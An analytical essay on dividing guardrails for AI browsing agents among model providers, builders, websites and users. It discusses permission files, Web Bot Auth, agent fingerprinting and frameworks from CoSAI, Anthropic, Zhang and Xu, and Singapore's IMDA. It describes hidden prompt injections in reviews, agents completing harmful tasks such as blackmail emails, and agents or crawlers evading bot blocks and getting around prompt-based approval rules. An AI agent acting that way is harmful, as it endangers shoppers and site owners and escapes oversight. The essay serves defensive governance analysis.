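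Greenlight seems better suited to an airline's own booking system than to the open web. A rule about an "issue refund" tool has a clear meaning, while a rule about "click" has almost none. AWS explains that the gateway enforces its policies on the tool traffic that passes through it, so a builder would have to route the agent's browsing through it too. Blocking all destinations until someone approves them is another allowlist. Vardanyan would accept this limit, since he argues for specialised tools over general-purpose browsing. That may be good advice, but it doesn't help someone who wants an agent for arbitrary sites.

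### When the user asks for harm

Builders also have to handle users who ask the agent to do harm. Scale AI's BrowserART test contains 100 such requests, including sending blackmail emails and guessing passwords, which the agent attempts mostly on imitation websites. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that in the original results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the requests succeeded 12% of the time when the model was a chatbot and 74% when it controlled a browser. The model's safety training protected people much less once a builder put it in a different application.

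In January 2025 Invariant Labs, which develops security tools for agents, ran the test with two checks of its own on an agent called OpenHands. Invariant Labs' *Enhancing Browser Agent Safety with Guardrails* (2025) reports these results:

| Checks in use | Harmful tasks completed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 67 |
| Text the agent is about to type | 38 |
| Text the agent is about to type, and the user's request | 0 |

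The check on typed text let through an email in which the agent pretended to be a supplier, because the wording was harmless in itself, although the user's request made the deception plain. The checks on the request and on typed text both used the same model that ran the agent, so the builder's contribution was to show that model the request or the text on its own, without the clutter of a web page.

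The zero is less impressive than it sounds. Invariant Labs counted a task as blocked whenever either check triggered. This was reasonable, because the original scoring sometimes counted a message the agent had typed but never sent. But the company reported no results for harmless tasks, and a check that blocked everything would also have scored zero. The models are nearly two years old.

In 2026 Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to plant attacks in records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. This is evidence that outside testing can improve an application-side check, but only weak evidence of how well such a check would stop a browser user who asks for help with fraud.

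### Whether builders will do the work

Most of these checks come from companies with security teams. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious flaws in Chrome's agent, and can quickly send users fixes through automatic updates. A small company selling a shopping assistant probably can't do either.

In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu makes a broader case for focusing on the software around the model. He argues that a modest model in a well-designed application can be more dependable than a leading model in a poor one, and that institutions can specify permissions, approvals and records in that software. But he warns that organisations with little engineering capacity may end up relying on hosted systems they can't easily inspect, change or replace. A survey of companies that use agents, by the software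 vendor SAP LeanIX, points to similar problems. Only 17% could see how their agents performed and whether they followed the rules, and 48% had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing them, according to Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026).

Builders also have a reason to leave checks out, because confirmations interrupt customers and false alarms spoil tasks. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A shopping assistant that keeps asking for confirmation could lose customers to one that doesn't. Few shoppers will ask for an audit trail, but builders in some industries have a reason to keep one. LoanLogics wants a record of why its agents made each decision, because lenders have to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks.

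Supporters of builder ownership can reply that a small company doesn't have to invent its own checks. The code for SPIDES is public, Amazon's agent sandbox is open source, and Liu wants public funding for open reference designs that poorer institutions can adapt. These resources would lower the cost considerably, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do. Bice refused to estimate how long that takes, because a customer's legal and finance teams may want incompatible things and people have to settle conflicts that software can only find. A builder can also copy sample code without completing it, such as Google's, which approves every flagged action.

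Outside pressure could address the incentive. Liu suggests that public bodies require proper documentation and controls when they buy agents. Google says it may change the rules of the Chrome Web Store, where builders distribute browser extensions, to take account of agents. Such rules could require confirmations or site limits, but they wouldn't bind a company that runs its agent in a remote browser without an extension in the store.

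## The case for the site

Agents in remote browsers and agents built on open-weight models can escape some of the other parties' guardrails, but they must still send requests to the retailer's server. The retailer can apply one rule to every order that arrives there, regardless of which company built the agent or which model it uses. No other party can do this, which is the main argument for giving the site a large share of the guardrails.

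The site also owns the system the agent is using and bears much of the damage. Its servers carry the load, and its staff deal with stolen cards, fake reviews and unwanted orders. The load argument is weaker if only browsing agents are counted. eCommerceNews cites a Cloudflare figure that automated visitors produced 57.5% of web traffic in June 2026, but that includes all non-human traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) reports that, in data from the security company Human Security, traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew enormously in 2025 but was still a tiny share of the total. More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic in that data involved retail, media or travel, so a shop has more reason to worry than most sites.

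A site's developers know what each button does, which an application often can't tell before it clicks. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel site that would let an assistant check seats but not pay for a booking without a person's approval.

A site can enforce some rules without knowing whether a visitor is an agent. A retailer can ask for the card's security code before it ships to a new address, or limit how many orders an account may place in an hour. These checks can't distinguish an order the shopper wanted from one her agent placed by mistake, because both reach the server as orders from her account. For rules that apply only to agents, the site has to tell agents what the rules are and find out which visitors are agents.

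### Published rules

A site's weakest tool is a clause in its terms of service. The printer retailer has one, but it doesn't stop the assistant from clicking. To enforce it, the retailer has to discover the visit and then close the account or go to court. Amazon can afford to threaten Perplexity with legal action, but a small shop usually can't.

A robots.txt file puts some of a site owner's wishes into a form that software can read. It is a text file listing the parts of the site that automated visitors should stay out of. The file is easy to write, and sites have used the format since 1994. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of 12 million sites had one with at least one instruction in July 2025.

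The robots.txt format suits crawlers, which fetch pages and follow links. A shop can use it to keep crawlers out of its checkout pages, but not to let an agent fill a basket while requiring it to stop before paying. Compliance is also voluntary. Marro and colleagues note that major search engines consistently follow robots.txt files, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often don't.

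People disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user has asked for the visit. Perplexity's comparison with a human assistant supports the view that it doesn't, since a person who opens a page in a browser never checks the file. A site owner can answer that the request still comes from software, and that one company's software may make such visits for millions of people.

Agents' compliance with sites' access rules is mixed and poorly documented. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, six of the 30 agents came with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt, but agents that carry out tasks for users often ignored it. Browser Use advertised that its agent bypasses anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". For 16 agents, the index found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to admit only humans) or how the agent gets access to sites.

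Page fetchers load a single page in real time to help answer a user's question. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. TollBit, which monitors bots and licenses content, gains if publishers think they need its services, and it could count only the fetchers it recognised. The figure also doesn't show that any operator broke a promise, because an operator may never have promised to follow robots.txt on a user's behalf.

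Many site owners who name these fetchers in their robots.txt files want them to stay away. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* found that, in a sample of 8,419 valid robots.txt files, rules naming ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, disallowed it about three times as often as they allowed it. Zyte sells web scraping, so its interests are opposed to TollBit's.

### A file for clicks and forms

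Marro and colleagues propose a second file, agent-permissions.json, for what agents do on a page. A site would publish it at a standard address, and could attach different rules to particular pages. Each rule names an action, the part of the page it applies to, and whether agents may do it. The printer retailer could write this rule for its order button:

```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
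  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

An agent that follows the file may click the button only after a person has approved. Other modifiers can limit how often an agent acts, how many actions it runs at once, or when it may act. For example, a forum could allow ten posts an hour. These limits help because an action that is harmless once can overload a server when repeated hundreds of times a second.

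Some rules a site wants to set don't apply to a particular button, so the file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language. A site might require agents to add "_bot" to the username of any account they create, or forbid them to send private messages to users. The last part of the file lists any structured interface the site would prefer agents to use.

The site writes these rules, but it depends on the application builder to apply them. Code in the application reads the file and checks each proposed click against it before the browser acts. This works well for a rule about a button, but the guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. Marro and colleagues have released a library for builders and a tool that drafts the file from a site owner's instructions, so the idea can be built, but site owners and builders may not adopt it.

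They expect builders to cooperate because agents that follow the rules should run into fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. They also admit that the file suits shops, booking systems and public services better than sites that live on advertising. A news site loses money when an agent reads an article in place of a person, even if the agent follows every rule.

### Signed identification

A site can reward agents for following its rules only if it can recognise them. A visiting program gives its name in the User-Agent line of each request, but anyone can copy another program's name. IP addresses are harder to fake, but many companies' agents may share the addresses of one cloud service.

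Web Bot Auth replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The company running the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a few details, including the site it is contacting, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
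3. The site, or a service that handles traffic for it, fetches the public key from that address or uses a saved copy.
4. If the signature matches, the site can treat the address as the agent's name. It can then log, slow down, admit or block visits under that name.

The two sides don't need an existing relationship, which matters on the open web. A retailer could recognise the small company's shopping assistant on its first visit without a prior contract or shared password.

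A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The retailer would learn which company's assistant had arrived, but not which shopper sent it or whether she had agreed to spend $250.

The basic signature also offers fairly limited protection. If it covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. An agent can include the exact page in the signature, but doesn't have to. The signature covers the content of a submitted form, such as the details of an order, only if the agent adds a digest of it. If someone steals the key, the owner can remove the public half, but sites will keep accepting signatures made with the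 key until they refresh their saved copies.

An operator with a bad record can drop its address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the system for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has not finished the specification. Its working group adopted a first draft on 1 September 2026, though the group's charter had set April 2026 as the date for sending a standard to the IETF's steering group. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish more information about their agents. Companies can sign requests before the standard is final, and OpenAI already does for ChatGPT Agent. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the Index's 30 agents that signed its requests.

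A signature with a lasting name also lets sites track and single out whoever uses it. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted agents, and limit how often they send requests, without tying a request to a particular sender. That would protect privacy better but be less useful to a retailer that wants to know whom to contact about a faulty agent.

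### Recognising agents that don't sign

At the end of 2025, a site would have had trouble recognising most agents from what they declared. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index published a stable User-Agent and a list of IP addresses that a site could check. Six used a User-Agent like ordinary Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI, though some of those agents may do so anyway.

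Sites can't always rely on published names to identify agents either. Perplexity publishes the names of its fetchers, but Cloudflare reported finding undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identities to get around blocks.

Two teams tested whether a site can recognise agents without the agents' help. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They ran seven agents through it 1,000 times each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. A script on the page recorded browser properties, such as screen size and fonts, and the visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

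The agents behaved quite differently from the students. Their pointers jumped to where they clicked, with no movement in between. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields. Manus typed, but averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers. They also recorded the timing of requests and the technical details a browser sends when it opens a connection. Both teams trained a classifier to identify the visitor. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.

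| Evidence used | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | not tested separately |
| Encrypted connection setup | not tested | 0.74 |
| Request headers | not tested | 0.79 |
| Behaviour on the page | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| All evidence together | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These scores are higher than ordinary websites should expect. When Wang and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on the third, the behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may be partly because several agents ran on the same few laboratory machines, and their browser properties mostly matched the machine. The shopper's assistant works in her own browser, so it would have her screen size and fonts.

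Kang's study has a similar problem. Its behavioural evidence included which test pages a visitor had reached, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, a clue that a real shop doesn't get. The human participants also used one of the researchers' laptops, which would have made their connections unusually alike.

Both classifiers could only choose among visitors in their training data, so neither could name a new agent. Telling an agent from a person may be easier than telling one agent from another, and the jumping pointer suggests that it currently is. But neither team tested an agent designed to avoid detection. A developer could add curved mouse movements and slower typing, and Wang's team expects an arms race between detection and evasion.

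A site also has to decide quickly, before the agent has finished. Kang and colleagues' score passed 0.6 after three requests when all the evidence was combined. Wang and colleagues' score levelled off after about a minute. A shop could let a visitor it was unsure about browse for that long and decide at the checkout, where a mistake would cost more.

### Blocking

A site that recognises an agent can refuse its requests, show it a CAPTCHA or slow it down. These measures are much stronger than a published rule because they don't require the agent's builder to cooperate, but they work only if the site recognises the agent.

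Wang's team turned on both of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent the seven agents back to their site. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the Claude and Comet agents ran on the researchers' own computers and kept working. ChatGPT Agent also finished, although Cloudflare blocked some requests that carried the ChatGPT-User name. The test covered only the free service, and Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

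Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably caught it because it had identified itself. This creates a bad incentive, because if sites manage to block only the agents that identify themselves, builders will learn not to identify their agents. Signed identification will spread only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones.

### Offering tools

WebMCP lets a site's developers define tools such as "search printers" or "place order", which an agent in the browser can call instead of looking for the right button. Marro and colleagues argue that structured interfaces of this general kind are more efficient, more reliable and easier to audit than clicking, and give the site more control.

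Named tools from the site also help the application builder, who could make its checks more precise by requiring confirmation for every tool that places an order.

The site takes on duties in return. Applications that follow Google's advice skip confirmation for tools marked as read-only, so a retailer that carelessly marks "place order" that way could remove the shopper's last chance to object. The retailer also has to keep each tool's description accurate when the code behind it changes. If "search printers" returns customer reviews, the retailer should separate them from its own text. It still has to check every order on its server, because a tool call is only a request and the agent making it may have been misled.

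Even if a site offers tools through WebMCP, an agent can avoid the conditions on those tools by clicking through the pages instead, unless the site can recognise and block it.

### When the site is the danger

The case for the site assumes that the site is honest. A fraudulent shop has no wish to protect the visitor, and it controls everything the agent sees, so it can describe a purchase as a price check. It can even use agent-permissions.json to manipulate the agent, because the file's guidelines go into the model's prompt. Marro and colleagues therefore tell builders to treat the file as untrusted, like any other text from a page.

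A sensible reply is to let a site's rules narrow what an agent may do but never widen it. If the retailer's file requires approval for an order, the application should ask the user, but if a file lists approval as unnecessary, the application should still follow its own rule. This removes most of the danger, but restrictions can also harm users. For example, a subscription service could allow agents to click "subscribe" but not "cancel".

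So the site can't be the only owner of the guardrails that protect the user. It has a much better claim to those that protect its own servers, staff and other customers, because it has both an interest in protecting them and the knowledge to do it.

### Most sites have no policy

Even honest sites mostly haven't stated what AI agents may do. In February 2026, a company called Maango crawled 999,316 of the web's most popular domains and looked for eight kinds of machine-readable AI policy. *Study of 1M Domains Finds 90% Have Zero AI Agent Permissions Policy* reports that 90% of the domains had no AI-specific signal. Its author, who posts as mehula, is building infrastructure for AI agents and has a reason to emphasise the gap. But Cloudflare also found few stated AI preferences when it scanned the 200,000 most visited domains. According to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores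 sites on AI readiness* (2026), 78% of them had a robots.txt file and only 4% stated preferences about AI use.

The gap is probably wider for browsing agents than these figures suggest. Several of the eight formats deal with training, copying or summarising a site's content, so a site could use them without stating whether an agent may fill in a form. However, a crawl for machine-readable signals would miss bans that appear only in a site's terms, like the printer retailer's.

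People who think sites should own the guardrails can point to robots.txt, which spread across most of the web because adding it takes almost no effort. Shop software and hosting companies could supply a default permission file for agents in the same way. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the new file, since search engines gave sites a strong reason to care about robots.txt, and few agents yet look for any other file. In the meantime, someone other than the site has to decide what an agent should do when it finds no rule.

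Small sites may also hand the decision to a company such as Cloudflare, which can check signatures and block agents for all its customers at once. This makes site-side guardrails affordable, but the company then decides which agents reach many sites. A Cloudflare employee and a Google employee wrote the Web Bot Auth draft, and Google itself makes browsing agents. Under its charter, the IETF group is to avoid creating bottlenecks and to consider the extra burden on both bots and sites.

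### Who gets shut out

A large shop can use security as a reason to exclude agents that compete with its own. Amazon's objection to Comet could reflect a concern for customers, a wish to keep them on its own pages, or both, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Signed identification would help shops block agents that have caused trouble, but a dominant shop could use it just as easily to block a rival's agent.

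One test of a shop's rules is whether its own agent must follow them too. A rival can meet requirements such as a signature, a limit on requests and approval before payment. A flat ban on every agent but the shop's own is harder to justify as security. An anonymous scheme like Rescorla and Barnes's might also make it harder for a site to single out competitors, because the site would have less information to identify them.

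Sites often exclude agents unintentionally. eCommerceNews reports that the research company D3 Research examined the 10,000 highest-ranked domains and found that some used broad blocks that shut out customer-facing agents along with crawlers collecting training data. Such a block can turn away a customer who was ready to buy.

Blocking agents does the most harm to people who need their help. Someone who can't see a page well or use a mouse may rely on an agent to fill in a form. Marro and colleagues list accessibility tools among the services that blanket blocking harms. Fingerprinting could make this worse by mistaking people for agents. A person who navigates by keyboard produces little mouse movement, and one who dictates may enter a whole sentence at once. Samples of 56 students and 30 other participants can't show how often a classifier would mistake such people for agents.

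Sites can reduce the harm by admitting agents that follow published rules and by offering tools that work without a mouse. They can also apply more of their checks to specific actions, such as purchases, instead of to visitors. A retailer that asks everyone for a card's security code at checkout doesn't have to work out whether a visitor who never moves the mouse is a shopping agent or a person using a keyboard.

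## The case for dividing the work

Asking every customer for a card's security code helps the retailer catch stolen cards, but it doesn't protect a shopper whose assistant has followed a hidden link to someone else's payment page. To prevent that, the model has to detect the attack or the small company's code has to block the visit, and neither the model provider nor the small company can remove the review that contains the link. People who want to divide the guardrails start from cases like this, because no single party has enough information, and enough power to act on it, to run every guardrail.

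They also argue that every check sometimes fails, so it helps to have another behind it. If the provider's classifier missed one attack in ten, and the builder's code missed one in ten of those, one attack in a hundred would get through. Real checks often do worse because they fail on the same attacks, especially when both rely on the same model. But a list of permitted sites doesn't depend on the page's text, so wording that fools a classifier has no effect on it.

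Few people object in principle to dividing the work, but people disagree about who should do what and who is accountable when several checks fail together.

### One accountable party for each task

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, offers the most detailed division. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, separates an AI system into five layers:

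- **Business and usage:** the organisation's own rules for AI, and the regulations of its industry.
- **Information:** the data that the system uses, and who may see it.
- **Application:** the product, including its connections to tools.
- **Platform:** the computing and services that run the model.
- **Model provider:** the training and supply of the model.

CoSAI then describes eight roles. They include the model provider, the application developer, the user, and the suppliers of computing platforms and agent software.

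CoSAI's main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity", though several parties can do the work. The application developer is accountable for an application's safety systems, the organisation using the application does part of the work, and the model provider supports them. CoSAI also wants evidence for each assignment, such as a model provider's test reports or a builder's records showing that a person can stop the agent.

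Its example is a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to the attack and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider is accountable for isolating one customer's system from another's. The application developer is accountable for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is accountable for deciding what data it could reach and for planning for incidents. This division allows for backup checks, because each party remains accountable for its own even when another party's fail.

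The rule is weaker for highly autonomous agents. CoSAI grades autonomy from 0 to 5, on a different scale from the AI Agent Index's. When a person starts every action, the user or organisation is accountable. When a person approves plans or supervises the work, accountability moves to the application developer. At levels 4 and 5, where a person handles only exceptions or reviews results afterwards, the supplier of the agent software has "shared accountability" with the application developer. CoSAI therefore makes an exception for the agents that most need a clear owner, though it recommends that organisations using level 5 agents include accountability clauses in their contracts with the supplier.

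The framework also suits companies better than shoppers. In its tables, the end user and the organisation share one column and are accountable for usage policy, user training and access management. A business can give those jobs to its IT department, but the tables don't show who does them when the user is one person buying a printer.

CoSAI gives the site no role of its own. The closest role is the data provider, which supplies data for training, testing or running a model. A page that an agent reads could count as data for running the model, but CoSAI's examples are data marketplaces and companies that license datasets, and it expects them to check quality and track where the data came from. The retailer publishes reviews for shoppers and has never agreed to supply anyone's agent. For a finished application, another of CoSAI's tables makes the application developer responsible for the state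 of retrieved documents. If web pages count as retrieved documents, the small company is responsible for a review that it can't edit.

### What a model provider asks of its customers

Anthropic also divides the work, using its four components of an agent (model, harness, tools and environment). It warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic handles training and monitoring, and asks customers to be careful about the tools, data, permissions and environment they give an agent. In its example of an agent that files expense claims, the harness might include instructions to flag anything over $100, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation.

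Anthropic sells models, so it has an interest in this division. It says most policy discussion centres on the model and argues that safeguards must cover the other three components too. Customers control much of those three, so the argument also shifts some responsibility for failures to them. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Scale AI's tests provide good independent evidence that the application matters. Harmful requests succeeded far more often when an OpenAI model controlled a browser than when the same model was a chatbot. CoSAI's agreement is weaker support because an Anthropic employee reviewed its framework and co-chairs its technical steering committee.

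A more serious weakness is that Anthropic describes the components without saying who is accountable for them. It concludes that defending against prompt injection depends on "choices made by every party involved". If the provider's classifier misses an attack and the builder has also given the agent too much access, that conclusion doesn't settle which company is responsible for the result.

Shared tests of how well agents resist prompt injection would make it easier to agree on how to divide the work. Anthropic says there is no rigorous standard way to compare agents' resistance, and that nobody independently verifies the tests companies run on their own systems. It suggests that a standards body such as the US agency NIST maintain shared tests. A small builder could then find out how many attacks the model is likely to miss and decide how strict its own code needs to be.

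### A conditional right to send an agent

Both of these schemes leave out the site owner's wish to keep agents away. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) centres on that wish and examines who should decide whether a user may send an agent to do what she may already do by hand in her own account.

They build an economic model with three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform (the site where the user has her account). Each must invest before they can divide the benefits. For example, the small company might spend months adapting its assistant to the retailer's pages. If the retailer can ban agents whenever it likes, it can demand a large share of the benefit once the work is done, because the adapted assistant is worth much less without access. Economists call this hold-up. The company expects this, so it invests less from the start.

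Giving users an unconditional right to send agents to websites reduces that problem, but it leaves the agent provider with too little reason to prevent harm to others, such as an overloaded server or a leak of messages the user's friends sent her.

Zhang and Xu's solution is "certified delegation". A site can't refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it can still refuse one that fails the standard. In the model, the expected harm *K* falls as the agent provider's investment *i* rises:

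*K* = ρ<sub>0</sub> / (1 + ρ<sub>1</sub>*i*)

Here ρ<sub>0</sub> is the harm without any investment, and ρ<sub>1</sub> is how effectively investment reduces it. The main example uses ρ<sub>0</sub> = 0.15 and ρ<sub>1</sub> = 2, so a certifier that capped *K* at 0.0305 would require an investment of about 1.96. The table compares each arrangement with the best possible outcome, which has an investment of 1.89.

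| Who controls access | Agent provider's investment | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| The site | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certification decides | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real market. Certification did better than both alternatives in 13 of 14 variants, but all of them kept the crucial assumption that a single kind of investment makes an agent both more useful and safer. Under that assumption, a company that spent everything on a faster checkout would count as safer too. Nearly all of the simulated gain comes from more useful agents rather than reduced harm.

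There are other reasons not to rely on the numbers. The reported harm under certification is 0.020, but the formula gives 0.0305. Recalculating welfare from the listed investments doesn't change the ranking of the three arrangements, however. The best standard also requires the agent provider to spend more than it would choose to by itself, so certification might need subsidies or lower access fees to work. The argument about hold-up is still plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence that certification would halve the losses.

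The practical requirements don't depend on the simulation. To get certified, an agent provider would have to show that:

- the user has explicitly authorised the task and can withdraw that permission
- the agent uses only the data it needs
- it respects limits on how often it sends requests
- it keeps logs of permissions, actions and confirmations
- the provider can respond to incidents, including prompt injection
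- the provider accepts responsibility when the agent exceeds its authority.

Certification would be specific to a task, so permission to compare printers wouldn't include permission to buy one. It also wouldn't protect an agent that defeats CAPTCHAs or gets around a site's security.

Each party has duties in return. The agent provider is responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised, missing logs and unsafe automation under its control. The platform must secure its login and interface, honour valid credentials, and give and log its reasons when it refuses a certified agent. The account holder must not use the agent for fraud or knowingly override required warnings. Zhang and Xu favour independent certifiers under public oversight where a platform competes with the agents it would judge, as Amazon does with Perplexity's.

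The term "agent provider" combines the model provider and the application builder. It fits OpenAI, which makes both GPT and ChatGPT. In the printer example, it would mean the small company, and the scheme would leave out the company that trained the model. If the model obeys the hidden line, it isn't clear whether the small company had that failure "under its control". The scheme also covers only accounts that the user already has, so it imposes no duties on the stranger whose page collects card details.

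### The organisation that deploys the agent

Singapore's government puts the organisation that deploys an agent in charge of dividing the work. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework applies to organisations that build their own agents and to those that buy them. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

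IMDA tells these organisations to define who is responsible for what, among their own staff and with outside vendors, because involving many companies can spread accountability thinly. The May version also distinguishes companies that supply platforms from those that build applications on them.

This helps outsiders, because a shop with a complaint could go to whoever deployed the agent without having to work out which supplier was at fault. But the deploying organisation may not be able to fix the problem. IMDA itself treats an agent from an outside vendor as a higher risk, because the buyer may have limited visibility into it and control over it.

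One of IMDA's case studies shows how a single organisation can divide tasks between an agent and its staff. Dayos, which sells automation software, scored requests to its own IT help desk by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer has to approve the fix. It does not work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

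A shopping assistant's builder could ask the same questions about each purchase, but may not know in advance whether a customer can cancel an order, because on an arbitrary website the retailer decides that. Dayos controls both the agent and the help desk, so it can find out what its staff can undo.

IMDA treats websites as external systems in its discussion of risk. An agent might overwhelm a site with requests, or untrusted data on the site might mislead the agent, and the deploying organisation has to consider both risks. The guidance is not addressed to a retailer whose site the agent merely visits.

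### Where the four agree and conflict

The table shows the main duties under each scheme.

| Scheme | Model provider | Application builder | Visited site | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Tests the model and discloses weaknesses | Limits access, checks inputs, builds a way to stop the agent | No separate role | Follows usage rules and reports problems |
| Anthropic | Trains the model and monitors attacks | Chooses tools, data, permissions and environment | Part of the environment | Chooses tools and sets permissions |
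| Zhang and Xu | Not separated from the agent provider | As agent provider, meets the certification standard | Secures its interface and justifies refusals | Authorises the agent and gives honest instructions |
| IMDA | An outside vendor whose duties the deployer should define | Accountable if it deploys the agent | An external system | Uses the agent responsibly |

All four expect someone outside the model to limit what the agent can reach, and all want a person to keep some control over important actions. They also agree that written instructions to the model are not enough. IMDA is the most direct about this in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. It recommends enforcing human approval in the system where possible, because an agent may forget or get around an approval rule in its prompt.

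IMDA and CoSAI disagree over who answers for an agent that a business has bought. IMDA starts with the business that deployed it. CoSAI would divide accountability by layer and, for the most autonomous agents, share part of it between two suppliers. The two approaches can be compatible if the business answers to outsiders and then holds its suppliers accountable, but it needs contracts that let it do so.

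The proposals differ most on a site's power to refuse agents. Zhang and Xu would take away part of that power once an agent is certified. The other schemes don't call for sites to accept agents, so in practice sites keep their existing power to block them.

Some jobs also lack an owner. CoSAI, Anthropic, and Zhang and Xu don't clearly assign anyone to separate strangers' reviews from the retailer's own text, although a generous reading of Zhang and Xu's duty to secure the interface might cover it. They also don't settle what an agent should do on a site that has published no rules for agents, which is the normal case. None of the three clearly requires a company that detects a hidden instruction to tell the site displaying it.

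### When the site has signed nothing

Critics of dividing the work expect such gaps. The AI Agent Index found unclear responsibility in layered products, and this also makes agents hard to evaluate reliably.

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* describes how AI vendors responded when the author's security company reported weaknesses it had found that let attackers steal data, exploit AI browsers and corrupt the memories of AI systems. The vendors "almost universally" replied that the problem wasn't theirs. They accepted responsibility for the model, but considered prompt injections, website flaws and browser problems out of scope.

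A company that finds such flaws benefits when vendors and their customers take the flaws more seriously. The article doesn't name the vendors, count the reports or include the vendors' side. A vendor may also fix a flaw that its security programme doesn't formally cover, and Google pays researchers for some flaws in Chrome's agent, so practice varies. Still, the replies are to be expected when each company can set its own boundaries and exclude the awkward flaws.

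The article and CoSAI both propose naming the owner beforehand. Cloud computing already works this way. The cloud company secures its buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own data and settings.

Dividing the work is a good answer for companies that have contracts with each other. If the model provider has accepted accountability for the model's susceptibility to injection and the builder for access limits, the provider can't dismiss a report by blaming the builder's settings, and the builder can't blame the model when it let the browser go anywhere. The companies still have to agree on penalties and compensation for failures, which CoSAI leaves to law and contracts. A small builder may also have little power to negotiate with a large model provider.

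The retailer is in a different position because it has signed no contract. Some safeguards can protect it without its cooperation. The small company can promise to limit its assistant's requests, keep logs and answer complaints, and its contract with the model provider can require all of this. But the retailer may never see that contract and usually couldn't enforce it. Its practical remedy is still to block the assistant, if it can recognise the assistant's visits.

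Other tasks need the retailer's help, because only it can remove the hidden line from its page, label its reviews reliably or correct a tool that it has wrongly marked as read-only. The model provider and the builder could name the retailer as accountable for these tasks, but that wouldn't oblige it to act. If the builder then relaxed its own checks, naming the retailer would be worse than leaving the tasks unassigned.

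A better default is to make the builder accountable for handling whatever the site has not done. Its application would treat all page text as untrusted until the site supplies labels, and ask the user before placing any order, however the site has marked its tools. CoSAI comes close to this when it makes the application developer responsible for retrieved documents. This keeps one party accountable on the open web, but often not the one best able to do the job. Naming an owner therefore removes much of the confusion about blame but reduces the danger only partly, because a builder that has to guess which text came from a stranger will make mistakes that the retailer could have avoided.

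A site could take on duties voluntarily, for example by publishing a permission file or offering tools, in the hope of more orders. A large shop might find this worthwhile, while a volunteer-run forum probably wouldn't. Otherwise a legislator or regulator would have to impose the duties. Certified delegation would need such a mandate to bind an unwilling platform, and Zhang and Xu's model doesn't determine who should do the certifying.

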